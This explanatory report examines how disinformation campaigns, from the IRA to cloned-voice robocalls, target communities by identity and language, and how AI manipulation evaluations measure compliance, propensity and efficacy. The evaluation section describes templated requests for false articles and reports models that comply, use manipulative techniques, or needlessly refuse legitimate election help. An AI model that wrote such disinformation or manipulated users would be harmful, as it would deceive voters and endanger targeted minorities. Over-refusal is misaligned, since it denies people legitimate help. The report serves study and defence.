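# Which communities bear the harms of AI-driven information manipulation, and how evaluations miss them

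## How information manipulation reaches and harms a community

Information manipulation is the deliberate use of false, misleading or covertly sourced information to influence what people believe or do. Governments and private political operatives both run such campaigns, and they often choose their audience by race, language, religion or immigration status. Artificial intelligence has made the campaigns cheaper and easier to scale. The European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2026), detected 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025, and one in four involved the use of AI tools to produce or distribute the content. The service does not monitor all regions or languages, so the true number is probably higher, and the share involving AI could be higher or lower.

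Disinformation is false or misleading information that someone spreads on purpose. In Florida in 2020, for example, advertisers targeted Latino voters with ads that falsely tied Joe Biden to the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to Human Rights Watch's *Disinformation About US Elections Targets Communities of Color* (2024). A voter who believed such an ad and forwarded it to a family chat would be spreading misinformation, because they would not intend to mislead anyone. The Council of Europe defines disinformation slightly more narrowly, as falsehoods that people knowingly share to cause harm.

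Information manipulation is the wider term because its content need not be false. Someone who poses online as a Black activist and urges Black voters to sit out an election may post only opinions, but is still lying about their identity. The Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024) describes this tactic, and the Russian campaign of 2016 included calls for Black voters to boycott the vote. Such a post is also a suppression message, meaning one intended to keep people from voting, whether by false instructions, intimidation or calls to abstain. A plainer example is the robocalls (automated calls that play a recording) that told people on the day of Texas's 2020 presidential primary that voting would take place a day later.

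Targeting means choosing who will receive a message, by identity, place, language or behaviour. Exposure means receiving the message, whether or not the sender chose that person. In August 2020, two operatives targeted Detroit by having a recording sent to phone numbers registered in its zip codes. A man in Rockland County, New York, was exposed to the same recording because his partner got the call and played it for him.

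### The path of a campaign

A lawsuit put the planning of that robocall on record. The emails and the script are in a federal judge's March 2023 ruling, *National Coalition on Black Civic Participation v. Wohl*, available on FindLaw.

Information manipulation starts with the choice of a target. In 2019, Jacob Wohl, a political operative, wrote a prospectus to raise money for a plan to lower turnout among groups that vote Democratic, including Black voters. In August 2020 he emailed his partner, the lobbyist Jack Burkman, proposing to send the call to "black neighborhoods" in seven cities. Burkman replied with his own list. They could not dial people by race, so they used location as a proxy.

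The next step is to produce the message. Wohl paid $250 to an actress who answered his Craigslist ad for a Black female voice. In the recording, she introduced herself as Tamika Taylor of a "civil rights organization", which was actually a political group the two men had set up to target Democratic candidates. She warned that voting by mail would put a person's details in a public database, which police would use to track old warrants and credit card companies would use to collect debts. She added that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention wanted the same records to track people for mandatory vaccines. A co-chair of New York's election board testified that no such database existed in the state.

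Burkman and Wohl paid Message Communications, a California company that broadcasts recorded calls, $1,000 by cheque to deliver their robocall. On 26 August 2020 the company sent it to 85,307 numbers. Nearly 12,000 of the calls went to Detroit residents, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Burkman and Wohl Sentenced for Intimidating Voters in Robocall Case* (2025). These figures count numbers dialled, and not everyone who gets a robocall listens to it.

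Before or after delivery, a message passes or fails moderation, the process by which a platform's staff or software blocks, labels or removes content. In the robocall case, the broadcasting company was in the moderator's position. Its head confirmed that the payment had arrived and told Burkman he was "all set".

After people react to a falsehood, a correction may follow, but in this case it came late. *Enjoining False Robocalls About Voting by Mail* (Federal Judicial Center, 2023) recounts that on 28 October, nine weeks after the robocall and six days before the election, Judge Victor Marrero ordered the two men to send a corrective call to every recipient. Two days later he found that they had still not given him enough information to judge whether they had complied. The Council of Europe warns that debunkings in general may arrive too late or never reach the audience that saw the falsehood.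 The criminal case took until December 2025, when a Michigan court put the two men on a year's probation.

EEAS analysts call the whole sequence of events behind a successful attack a "kill chain". They borrow the term because it prompts defenders to look for a countermeasure at every link. It is just as useful for finding where a community lacks protection, since a group can be poorly protected at one link and well protected at the others.

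### A simple account of group harm

How often people target a group, how many of its members the messages reach and how badly those members fare are three separate quantities. A rough formula keeps them apart:

H = N × e × t × s

N is the number of people in the group, and e is the share of them exposed. The average effect on those exposed is t, the extra share who end up doing or believing something they otherwise would not have. The harm from each changed outcome is s, and the total harm is H.

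In a hypothetical example, campaigns send two groups of voters messages warning them not to vote by mail. Thirty campaigns target Group A, which is large, but platforms moderate its language well and remove most of the posts. Only three campaigns target the much smaller Group B, but their recordings circulate in a few big community chats that no moderator reads, and no news outlet in the group's language contradicts them. Group B's members also live further from a polling station, so those who give up on voting by mail are less likely to vote in person.

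| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns aimed at the group | 30 | 3 |
| N, people in the group | 400,000 | 60,000 |
| e, share exposed | 4% | 45% |
| People exposed (N × e) | 16,000 | 27,000 |
| t, extra share of the exposed who give up voting by mail | 0.5% | 1% |
| People who give up voting by mail (N × e × t) | 80 | 270 |
| s, votes lost for each person who gives up | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| H, votes lost | 16 | 135 |
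| Votes lost per 100,000 members | 4 | 225 |

Group B loses about eight times as many votes as Group A in total, and over fifty times as many per head, even though Group A would rank first by ten to one on a count of campaigns. The formula doesn't include the number of campaigns, which matters only insofar as more campaigns expose more people or affect each of them more strongly.

A study of COVID-19 vaccine headlines found that exposure can far outweigh persuasive power. *Study shows impact of misleading headlines from mainstream news* (Walsh) describes how Jennifer Allen and her coauthors estimated something close to t by experiment. They showed thousands of survey participants headlines from 130 vaccine stories and measured how each affected their intention to get vaccinated. They then predicted the effect of every vaccine headline that more than 100 people had viewed on Facebook in the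 first three months of the US rollout, and combined the predictions with the number of views. Headlines that fact-checkers had flagged as false were more persuasive per view, but they drew only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views. Unflagged stories that hinted at harm from the vaccine reduced vaccination intentions by an estimated 46 times as much in total.

The experiments measured only intentions, so the effect on actual vaccinations is an estimate. The most influential headline was literally true and came from an ordinary newspaper, the *Chicago Tribune*, so the study is evidence more about how harm adds up than about manipulation.

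Some of the four factors are also harder to estimate than others. A census gives N, and experiments can estimate t, at least for their participants. Exposure is hard to observe in private chats and phone calls, and s is partly a judgement about what a loss is worth. Because the factors are multiplied together, an error in the least certain one produces a proportional error in H.

### Harms that a changed opinion does not capture

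Persuasion experiments mostly ask people how much they agree with a statement before and after they read something. This is a reasonable way to measure changes in opinion, but it misses much of the harm to a community.

Information manipulation can stop people from voting without changing their opinions. A Texan who believed the robocall about the primary and turned up a day late still supported the same candidate. Manipulation can also harm people who do vote. The plaintiffs in the robocall suit argued that voters who believed the call had to choose between risking COVID-19 at a polling station and not voting.

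A message can harm people by frightening them, even if it changes nothing a poll would measure. Gene Steinberg, who heard the call through his partner, had an old nonviolent conviction and testified that the warning about police had "profoundly scared" him. Another plaintiff, Andrea Sferes, had outstanding medical debt and worried about collectors. The same recording would have meant much less to someone with neither debts nor a criminal record, which is one reason an average effect can be a poor guide to how a message affects particular people.

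Manipulation can also make people withdraw from public life. Steinberg voted in person that November, so a turnout study would record no effect on him. But after he moved house, he asked the election board to take him off the register because he did not want anyone to use his information to intimidate him. Eda Daniel, in Ohio, stopped wanting to answer her phone. The coalition that brought the suit diverted $10,000 to $20,000 worth of staff time and technology to countering the recording. Some of that came from a Detroit call centre that was encouraging residents to take part in the census, so the harm also reached people who may never have heard the recording. These accounts come from people who chose to sue, so they show that such harms happen but not how common they are.

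With violence, the victims may never have received the message. If a rumour spreads that members of a religious minority are kidnapping children, the danger to that minority comes from neighbours who believe it.

### Receiving a lie and being the subject of one

A community can be the audience for a manipulation campaign, as Black voters in Detroit were, or its subject, or both. In the 2018 and 2020 elections, for example, operatives targeted Latino communities with the false claim that immigration officers were patrolling polling places, which threatened the same people who received it.

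The formula needs care when a lie deceives one group and harms another. For a lie about a minority, N, e and t describe the audience that hears and believes it, while s describes the harm to the minority. Measuring exposure only within the minority would give a figure near zero and miss the harm.

The distinction between the people a lie is about and the people who read it also affects how to interpret tests of AI models. For *To Lie or Not to Lie* (2026), Khan, Dogan and colleagues built 440 requests for articles making false claims, with blanks for details such as a country, nationality or religious group. One template asks for an article about a religious group's leaders selling women as slaves, and another for an article stating that an HPV vaccine developed in a given country causes infertility. The researchers can fill the country blank with any of 195 countries and write the request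 in any of eight languages. The blank determines whom the lie is about, while the language largely determines who can read it. An article in Urdu about a Nigerian vaccine would reach Urdu readers and damage trust in Nigeria's medicine, so a weak safeguard on that request would be a different problem for each population.

### What a manipulation evaluation asks

Most AI models tested for manipulation are language models, programs that produce text in reply to a written request. A manipulation evaluation tests whether a model manipulates people, helps others do so, or succeeds in changing minds or behaviour. Each of these has its own measure, and it is easy to mistake a good score on one for a good score on all three.

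Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative techniques. Testers count the replies that contain, say, an appeal to guilt or a false sense of urgency, whether or not those replies persuade anyone.

The compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that a model carries out. A model that wrote 330 of 440 requested articles would have a compliance rate of 75%. In part of their study, Khan and colleagues had native speakers of each language read every reply and mark it as complied or refused. On an initial sample of 100 replies, the annotators agreed 97% of the time. The label is easy to apply because it records only whether the model complied, so a clumsy article that would fool nobody counts the same as a polished one.

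Companies sometimes publish a figure that resembles a compliance rate but measures something different. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports a test of two Claude models on 300 harmful election requests, such as attempts to get misinformation written, and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 "responded appropriately" 100% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time, meaning that they declined harmful requests and helped with legitimate ones. A model that refused everything would score 50% on this measure but have a compliance rate of zero. A score of 99.8% means about one wrong answer in 600, which could be a piece of election misinformation or a needless refusal to help with a voter registration drive. Scores were lower in simulated conversations that followed the step-by-step tactics of an influence operation, at 94% for Opus and 90% for Sonnet.

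Efficacy is how much contact with a model changes what people believe or do, compared with a control group of similar people who had no such contact. It is the closest an evaluation comes to t, but measuring it requires human participants, which makes it slow and expensive. Testers can't reliably infer efficacy by counting manipulative techniques. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) found that propensity, or how often a model uses such techniques, did not consistently predict efficacy. Even a sound measure of efficacy supplies only one of the four factors. Who receives the messages and how much a changed outcome harms them depend on the community and the channels that reach it.

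## Which communities past campaigns targeted

The most fully documented campaign to choose its audiences by race was run by Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA), a St Petersburg company whose employees posed online as Americans before and after the 2016 presidential election. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, published in October 2019, the Kremlin directed the work, and IRA operatives targeted no group of Americans more than African Americans. The tactic predates social media; the committee recounts that Soviet KGB officers once forged letters to sixty Black organisations describing atrocities that a militant Jewish group had supposedly committed against Black people.

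### The Internet Research Agency's audiences

The Senate Intelligence Committee reported that over 66% of the IRA's Facebook ads contained a term related to race. This figure doesn't show who saw the ads. It would include an ad attacking the Black Lives Matter movement that was written for white conservatives.

Two outside teams analysed the platforms' data for the committee, and both tried to identify the intended audience. One team, led by the security firm New Knowledge, sorted the IRA's 81 Facebook pages by audience. Its report, *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency*, by DiResta, Shaffer and colleagues, counts 30 pages for Black audiences, with 1,187,810 followers; 25 for the political right, with 1,446,588; and seven for the left, with 689,045. The other 19 were nearly empty.

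The IRA built more pages for Black audiences but gained more followers on the right. Engagement (likes, shares, comments and other reactions) leaned even further right. Five of the ten most engaging pages addressed conservatives, and only two addressed Black audiences. But one page, Blacktivist, which posed as a Black activist group, drew 11.2 million engagements, about a seventh of the total for all 81 pages.

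The balance was different on other platforms. Five of the IRA's ten biggest Instagram accounts focused on Black audiences. The IRA's Instagram posts drew more than twice as much engagement as its Facebook posts, although DiResta and colleagues thought paid "click farms" might have inflated the Instagram numbers. On YouTube, 1,063 of the 1,107 IRA videos concerned Black Lives Matter and police violence.

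The other team, from the University of Oxford and the analytics firm Graphika, studied the ads. Facebook let advertisers target people by interests, such as "Chicano rap". In *The IRA, Social Media and Political Polarization in the United States, 2012-2018*, Howard, Ganesh and colleagues mapped which interests the IRA tended to choose together and used the clusters to identify 20 audiences. The table adds up the clusters in four broader groups. It leaves out smaller audiences and ads with no chosen interest, so the rows don't sum to the total.

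| Audience | Ads | Share of spending | Times shown | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Americans | 1,097 | 28% | 15.9 million | 1.57 million |
| Conservatives | 370 | 30% | 5.4 million | 0.41 million |
| Latinos | 143 | 2% | 4.7 million | 0.55 million |
| Muslims | 57 | 5% | 0.5 million | 0.02 million |
| All ads aimed at a single audience | 2,855 | 100% | 33.7 million | 3.14 million |

The IRA spent about the same on conservatives as on Black Americans, but it showed its ads to Black audiences three times as often because they were cheaper to reach. Facebook sells ad space by auction, so a group that ordinary advertisers neglect is cheaper for a propagandist to target, whatever the propagandist thinks of the group. Showing an ad a thousand times cost the IRA roughly $1.30 for Black audiences and $4.20 for conservatives. Latino audiences cost even less than Black audiences.

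Both counts are limited because an interest in Martin Luther King Jr. is a rough proxy for race and the ads run well into 2017. Ads were also a small part of the IRA's work. It spent about $100,000 on them over two years, while its operating costs were around $1.25 million a month, and most of its output was unpaid posts.

On Twitter, which communities appear to have been targeted depends on how researchers categorize the accounts. An earlier scheme had put accounts posing as Black activists into a general "Left Troll" category. In *Black trolls matter*, Freelon, Bossetta and colleagues (2022) re-read all 218 accounts in that category and found that 107 presented themselves as Black. Together, the Black-presenting and left-wing accounts still equaled only 54% of the number posing as conservatives.

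But the Black-presenting accounts got a much bigger response per tweet. About 73% of their tweets were retweeted at least once, compared with less than half for every other type of account. They drew 22.7 million retweets, likes and replies in total, while conservative accounts drew 25.0 million from nearly three times as many tweets. The IRA's own accounts supplied under 1% of the retweets and replies in these categories, so most of the response came from outside the operation. Freelon and colleagues caution that they do not know the race of the people who responded.

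Many of the IRA's most successful posts for conservatives were about minorities. Stop All Invaders was among the pages with the most engagement, and one of its posts, about Barack Obama supposedly refusing to ban sharia law, was shared 312,632 times. Howard and colleagues found stock anti-Muslim claims in both the ads and the free posts, some of which called immigrants "parasites". A count that sorts targets by audience records this material as an attack on conservatives and omits the Muslims and immigrants it described, even if they bore the worst of its effects.

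### From "Black is beautiful" to "Don't go to vote"

The IRA's pages for Black audiences mostly did not look like propaganda. Young Mie Kim, a University of Wisconsin–Madison professor who studies digital advertising, examined about 3,500 of the IRA's ads. *Beware* (Kim, 2018) describes the IRA first attracting people with harmless posts about identity and later sending them messages about the election.

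Between February and July 2016, the Internet Research Agency (IRA) ran about twice as many non-political ads as political ones. After the primaries, it ran more political ads than non-political ones. In January 2016, one of its groups ran an ad that read "Black is beautiful!", and in August the same group used the same targeting settings for an ad attacking Hillary Clinton. On 1 November, another group advertised "Black girl magic!" to people interested in Martin Luther King Jr., Malcolm X and African American history. On 8 November, election day, an ad targeted at people with those interests told them to boycott the election.

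The harmless posts built trust and helped the IRA identify who would respond. Kim argues that rallies played a similar role. The IRA's ads promoted 234 events, and 205 of them were for people who were nonwhite, liberal or likely to vote for Clinton. Kim reasons that if the IRA had only wanted to divide Americans, the events should have been spread more evenly across the two sides.

This is good evidence of a plan, but it has weaknesses. Kim inferred from their matching settings that the early and late ads reached the same people, but Facebook could have shown them to different users with the same interests. The 205 events cover a broad political coalition, so they don't isolate race. One of the memo's examples of turnout suppression, an ad captioned "He didn't vote", is also dated a week after the election.

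The unpaid posts followed a similar timetable. DiResta and colleagues found only about five political posts on the IRA's Instagram accounts for Black audiences on 5 November, three days before the vote. Over the next few days, those accounts urged followers to stay at home or vote for Jill Stein, the Green Party candidate. One post that told Black people not to vote for Clinton, and then not to vote at all, got 453 engagements. The IRA's Blackstagram account drew far more on 5 November, with 18,250 likes and comments, but that account total may cover several posts. The platforms supplied no user comments and little other data showing how people responded to the suppression messages.

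Some of the IRA's suppression messages had other audiences. A Twitter persona posing as a liberal gay man repeatedly told Clinton supporters that they could vote online, apparently with little success. On Facebook and Instagram, though, the IRA aimed its suppression messages "almost exclusively" at Black users. It warned conservatives that Democrats would steal the election, which DiResta and colleagues read as an attempt to make them angry enough to vote. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, Kim also found no comparable effort to keep right-wing voters at home.

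The IRA tried to recruit Black Americans as well as discourage them from voting. Its operatives used a page called BlackFist to pay an activist roughly $700 to teach twelve self-defence classes in a park. They used another page, Black4Black, to collect personal information from Black-led businesses in Cleveland in return for free promotion. DiResta and colleagues found that the IRA recruited people far more often through its accounts for Black audiences than through its other accounts. The recruits had no reason to think they were working with anyone but fellow activists.

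### Robocalls, rumours and messages in other languages

The robocall that Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman commissioned in 2020 was far smaller, but its targeting is easier to prove because the two men wrote it down. Wohl's list of Black neighbourhoods covered Milwaukee, Detroit, Philadelphia, Charlotte, Richmond, Atlanta and Cleveland. Officials in New York, Pennsylvania, Ohio and Illinois later reported similar calls to residents of cities with large minority populations. Ohio prosecutors counted more than 8,100 calls to Cleveland and East Cleveland, of which about 3,400 reached a person or a voicemail box. If that rate held elsewhere, about 36,000 of the 85,307 numbers dialled would have reached a person or a voicemail box.

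In Ohio, Jack Burkman and Jacob Wohl pleaded guilty to telecommunications fraud in 2022, and the judge ordered them to spend 500 hours registering voters. The largest penalty came in 2023, when the Federal Communications Commission fined them $5.1 million for making 1,141 recorded calls to mobile phones without the owners' consent, not for lying or for targeting people by race. In 2024 they agreed to pay up to $1.25 million to settle the New York lawsuit. The headline of VladTV's *Jack Burkman & Jacob Wohl on Pleading Guilty to Black Voter Suppression* (2026) puts their fines at $6 million.

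The rumour that immigration officers patrol polling places is not documented in the same way. On election day in 2016, Twitter users shared a photo that appeared to show an officer arresting someone in a queue of voters. ProPublica reporters showed that it combined two unrelated pictures. The rumour returned in 2018, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement publicly denied carrying out operations at polling places. Nobody has counted the people who heard the rumour, and in most cases nobody knows who started it. Some of those who passed it on were probably trying to protect their neighbours.

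The rumour can frighten citizens as well as immigrants. A citizen whose husband or mother lacks legal status has reason to avoid immigration officers, and may not want the household's address on an official list.

Campaigns in other languages often draw on what a community fled or fears. The Florida ads linking Joe Biden to Nicolás Maduro targeted people whose families had left authoritarian left-wing governments. Just before the 2020 election, ProPublica found a message in at least two dozen groups on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, warning Chinese Americans that the government was preparing to send troops to put down riots. In September 2020 *El Nuevo Herald*, a Spanish-language newspaper in Miami, apologised for giving its Latino readers a paid supplement with racist and antisemitic articles that defamed Black and Jewish people.

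These examples show that such campaigns exist in Spanish and Chinese. They can't support a ranking of communities by how often they are targeted, because no one has assembled comparable data for any of these languages. The IRA files don't provide such data either. The company's ads aimed at Latino users drew a click about once in every nine showings, a slightly higher rate than its ads aimed at Black users, but Howard and colleagues note that the data Facebook provided covered only activity in English.

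### The Rohingya in Myanmar

In Myanmar, a campaign against the Rohingya preceded and accompanied mass killing. The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim people from Rakhine State, in the west of a mainly Buddhist country, and the government denies most of them citizenship. In August 2017, after attacks by Rohingya militants, the army began what it called clearance operations. A year later, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar (2018) reported that nearly 725,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh and that an estimate of 10,000 deaths was conservative. It called for senior generals to be investigated and prosecuted for genocide.

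The lies went mainly to the Buddhist majority. For years, nationalist monks, politicians and soldiers had described the Rohingya as illegal "Bengalis", as terrorists, and as part of a Muslim plan to outbreed Buddhists. Facebook was unusually effective at spreading these claims because, as the UN mission observed, most users in Myanmar treated it as the whole internet.

In October 2018 *The New York Times* reported that the army had also run a covert operation on Facebook, involving as many as 700 military personnel. They set up pages about pop stars, models and other celebrities, built large followings, then used the pages to spread false and inflammatory posts. Some posts included photographs of corpses, falsely presented as victims of massacres by Rohingya. The IRA's identity pages worked in much the same way. In August 2018 Facebook removed 52 pages and 18 accounts, including those of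 the army's commander, Min Aung Hlaing. Together with one Instagram account, they had almost 12 million followers, in a country with about 20 million Facebook users.

In 2017 the same operation sent Buddhists false warnings that Muslims were about to attack, and sent Muslims false warnings that Buddhists were. Muslims were therefore both recipients and subjects of the false messages.

It is uncertain how far the posts caused the killing. Soldiers carried out most of it under orders, and they could have done so without Facebook. But the propaganda could have drawn civilians into the violence and made the public willing to accept it. The UN mission said that the extent to which Facebook posts had led to violence needed an independent and thorough examination, and regretted that the company could not provide data on hate speech for the country.

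Facebook commissioned a review from BSR, a consultancy. In *Human Rights Impact Assessment*, BSR (2018) likewise wrote that the relationship between posts and offline harm was not fully understood, but it found that people had used the platform to incite violence. Facebook accepted that it had not done enough to prevent this. Because Facebook paid for the review and had an interest in the result, its admission is more credible, but the review's omission of particular posts is less reliable as evidence.

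An earlier case links a falsehood to deaths more directly. In July 2014, Facebook users spread a false accusation that the Muslim owner of a teashop in Mandalay had raped a Buddhist employee. Crowds gathered, and two men, one Muslim and one Buddhist, died in the riots that followed. The authorities blocked Facebook in the city, and the violence subsided. The victims lived hundreds of kilometres from the Rohingya, and the Buddhist man belonged to the group the accusation was meant to convince.

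### A Tigrayan professor in Ethiopia

In Ethiopia, a few Facebook posts may have led to the killing of Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University. After war broke out in November 2020 between the federal government and the ruling party of Tigray, a northern region, people of Tigrayan origin elsewhere in the country came under suspicion. *A Death Sentence for My Father* (Amnesty International, 2023) describes how posts in October 2021 gave Meareg's name, photograph and workplace, and accused him of helping Tigrayan forces. His son Abrham reported the posts to Facebook. On 3 November, armed men followed Meareg home and shot him.

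Abrham Meareg has sued Facebook's owner, Meta, in Kenya, where the company had based content moderators, and in April 2025 the High Court there agreed to hear the case. He alleges that the posts led to the killing. Their timing and details make this plausible, but the professor was already a visible Tigrayan in a hostile region and might have been attacked without them.

Unlike in Myanmar, no one has shown that a central organisation was behind the posts. Some harms require very little exposure. Here, the posts needed to reach only a handful of people who lived nearby and were willing to act on them. In the formula for group harm, N × e × t would be perhaps three or four, and s would account for nearly all of the harm.

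### Who sees and shares most false news

Research in the United States suggests that older people and Republicans, rather than the minorities that campaigns may pick out, may see most of the false news. *Less than you think* (Guess, Nagler and Tucker, 2019) examined what survey respondents who gave permission had posted on Facebook during the 2016 campaign. Only 8.5% had shared any link to a site known for fabricated news. People over 65 shared nearly seven times as many such links as the youngest adults, and 18% of Republicans had shared at least one, compared with under 4% of Democrats.

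Exposure to fake news was also concentrated. Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues matched 16,442 Twitter accounts to voter records in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2019). They found that 1% of these people accounted for 80% of the exposures to fake news sources. The people most likely to engage with these sources were conservative, older and very interested in politics.

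Later studies with far more data found similar patterns. *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023) used Meta's records for 208 million American users and found that most of the political news fact-checkers had rated false circulated among an almost entirely conservative audience. *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) examined a panel of more than 660,000 voters on Twitter in 2020 and traced 80% of the fake news links to 2,107 people, who were disproportionately older, female and Republican.

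The pattern for ordinary fake news also holds for the IRA's own tweets, which were part of a targeted foreign campaign. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) linked surveys of 1,496 Americans to the posts in their feeds between April and November 2016. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many IRA posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. Most of the posts reached people as retweets by ordinary accounts they followed, so the IRA's choice of audience only partly determined who received them.

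Exposure was also heavily concentrated, with 1% of respondents accounting for 70% of exposures to Russian posts. That is about fifteen people, and a few heavy users could easily distort a comparison of averages. Eady and colleagues therefore ran a regression that reduced the influence of extreme values and adjusted for other characteristics. Stronger Republican identification was still associated with more exposure. They found no meaningful effects of exposure on attitudes or votes.

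These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that disinformation falls mainly on marginalised groups. They are compatible with the narrower finding about suppression messages, because the IRA's calls for Black voters to stay at home were concentrated on Facebook and Instagram, while Eady and colleagues studied Twitter. The fake news studies counted links to websites, so they would have missed an Instagram image saying "don't vote" or a phone call.

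They also provide little information about race. A representative survey of about 1,500 people would include fewer than 200 Black respondents, and if exposure were as uneven among them as in the full sample, two people would account for most of the group's exposure. Freelon and colleagues found that Black-presenting accounts drew almost as much engagement as conservative ones, which suggests a large audience that party averages don't show. That audience may not have been Black, however, and their data also cover a much longer period.

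### Where investigators looked

The record of targets depends on what data investigators could get and what they chose to look for. The Senate Intelligence Committee relied largely on the platforms to identify Russian accounts, and acknowledged that no one knew the full scope of the activity. The platforms did not explain how they had found the accounts. If they started from known accounts and followed links to others, they would have found more accounts of the kinds they already had. The IRA's Black-targeted pages promoted one another heavily, so such a search would have found them more easily than isolated pages for smaller groups.

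The two studies for the committee and Kim's memo used overlapping data from the same companies, so they don't amount to three independent confirmations. Their comparisons within those data are more reliable. The same files included ads aimed at conservatives and ads aimed at Black Americans. Researchers looking for suppression messages could have found them in either group, but found them almost entirely in the ads aimed at Black Americans. Extra attention to Black audiences can't easily explain that difference, unless the platforms failed to detect a separate set of suppression ads aimed at conservatives.

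The public record probably undercounts campaigns against groups outside the files, so a low count for a small language community is weak evidence that few campaigns targeted it. Discovering a Spanish radio segment or a Vietnamese YouTube channel takes someone who speaks the language and has the time to listen. Black voters targeted by the 2020 robocall had an established civil rights coalition that could bring a lawsuit, and the suit made the private emails public. A newly arrived community with no legal organisation could receive a similar call without any public record of it.

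Research on false news usually starts from a list of websites that fact-checkers have already judged unreliable, and fact-checkers have worked mostly in English and on public posts. The research can therefore count someone who gets her news from voice messages in Haitian Creole as unexposed, even if she hears false claims every day.

### What "concentrated on marginalised groups" can mean

The IRA's right-targeted Facebook pages had more followers in total than its Black-targeted pages, but the Black-targeted pages had more relative to the size of the group they targeted. Black Americans made up about 12% of US adults, while over a third of adults called themselves conservative. The Black-targeted pages had about 40 followers per thousand Black adults, and the right-targeted pages had about 16 per thousand conservatives. These rates are rough, since some followers of the Black-targeted pages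 were surely not Black and some people followed several pages. They are still a better guide to a community's burden than total followers, which will nearly always be highest for the largest group.

The type of message matters as much. Most of the false news in American feeds reached conservatives, and much of it supported views they already held. Voter-suppression messages were a small part of the IRA's output and went mostly to Black users. A combined total counts a fabricated story about the Pope the same as an instruction not to vote, and the suppression messages barely affect it.

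When a campaign could lead to violence, its harm depends on exposure among the people who might attack. To measure how much the campaign harmed the Rohingya, a researcher would have to track what their neighbours and the army were reading, and then what happened in Rakhine.

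## What generative AI adds to targeting by identity and language

Campaigns aimed at a community have usually needed someone who could sound like a member of it. Jacob Wohl paid an actress $250 to voice the 2020 robocall, and the Internet Research Agency (IRA) paid staff in St Petersburg to post as Black Americans. Generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request) can now do much of this imitation.

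The saving matters most for small communities. Suppose a fluent writer charges $5,000 for a month of posts in a community's language (the figures here are invented). The cost per person is about 1.3 cents in a community of 400,000 and 8.3 cents in one of 60,000. If a language model cuts the total to $100, both fall below a fifth of a cent, and the smaller community is no longer too expensive to target.

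Delivery still costs money, though. Wohl and Jack Burkman paid $1,000 to broadcast their recording, four times what they paid for the voice. A free cloned voice would have cut their total bill by only a fifth.

### Writing in a language the attacker does not speak

The leading models write fluently in many languages, so someone who knows no Spanish can produce a convincing Spanish post. Politicians have already used AI in this way. *AI-pocalypse Now?* (Carr and Köhler, 2024) reports that in elections in Pakistan, Indonesia and India, AI produced audio and video of candidates speaking languages they did not know. Most of this material was not meant to deceive anyone, but the same tools would work just as well for an impostor.

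The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (DDIA) has warned that generative AI creates opportunities to spread falsehoods in the languages that US Latino communities use. It also said there was limited evidence that anyone had maliciously targeted Latinos this way.

Imitating a dialect or a community's way of talking is harder than translating, because members notice a wrong idiom. In NYU's *Google’s Bard writes convincingly about known conspiracy theories*, the computer scientist Laura Edelson argues that misinformation often works best when it is specific to a community, and that language models are good at writing in a community's voice. This was her expert opinion about an early generation of chatbots, and she offered no measurement.

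In *To Overcome AI-Enabled Propaganda, Support Communities Already Fighting It*, Woolley reports on his research team's interviews with 20 political technology vendors, campaign consultants and other experts during the 2024 US campaign. The interviewees said AI had its greatest impact in "cultural and linguistic mimicry", which lets a sender "look like a tribe member". They described campaigns analysing voter data, then generating messages in several languages with local and cultural detail. Many mentioned using these tools to sway minority communities and diaspora groups (people with roots in another country).

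These people know what campaigns buy, but vendors have a reason to exaggerate what their products can do. Woolley warns that genuine uses of AI are hard to separate from "wishful marketing". Twenty interviews can show that the practice exists, but not how many voters received such messages or changed their minds, or how much of the material was ordinary canvassing in Spanish or Tagalog.

Woolley also suggests that mimicry might work better in languages other than English, because there is little material about politics and voting in those languages to compete with a false message.

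An attacker who can't read a language can't check a model's output in it, and may send posts that sound foreign to the people they are meant to fool. This is probably a bigger problem with dialects, because models have less text in them to learn from. But when each attempt costs almost nothing, an attacker can keep trying even if many attempts fail.

### Invented reporters and a cloned president

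A false persona needs a plausible history and a steady supply of writing in a consistent voice. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were using ChatGPT to create both. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the operatives invented seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated news stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher who studies influence operations, said the copy seemed authentic enough that legitimate outlets published it.

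The IRA spent years building audiences for its fake activist pages, whereas the Iranian operatives used publications that already had readers. Many immigrant communities rely on small outlets, which often lack the staff to check a freelance writer's background. But Ahmed does not say that the operatives chose publications by their readers' ethnicity, so the case is evidence about personas, not targeting. OpenAI could detect the operation because the operatives used its service. If a group ran a freely downloadable model on its own computers, no company would have a similar record of its activity.

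Voice cloning lets an attacker use trust that someone else has earned. In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received a robocall in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice. It was a suppression message, urging them to save their votes for November. Days later, the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls (Tuquero, 2024, *‘Not the AI election’*).

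The New Hampshire robocall that cloned Biden's voice is the best-known AI suppression message in the United States, but it is poor evidence of targeting by race. It was aimed at Democratic primary voters, in a state where about nine in ten residents are white. It does show that cloning lets a caller use a voice listeners recognize. Nearly every American knows Biden's voice, while "Tamika Taylor" in the 2020 robocall was a stranger to everyone who heard her.

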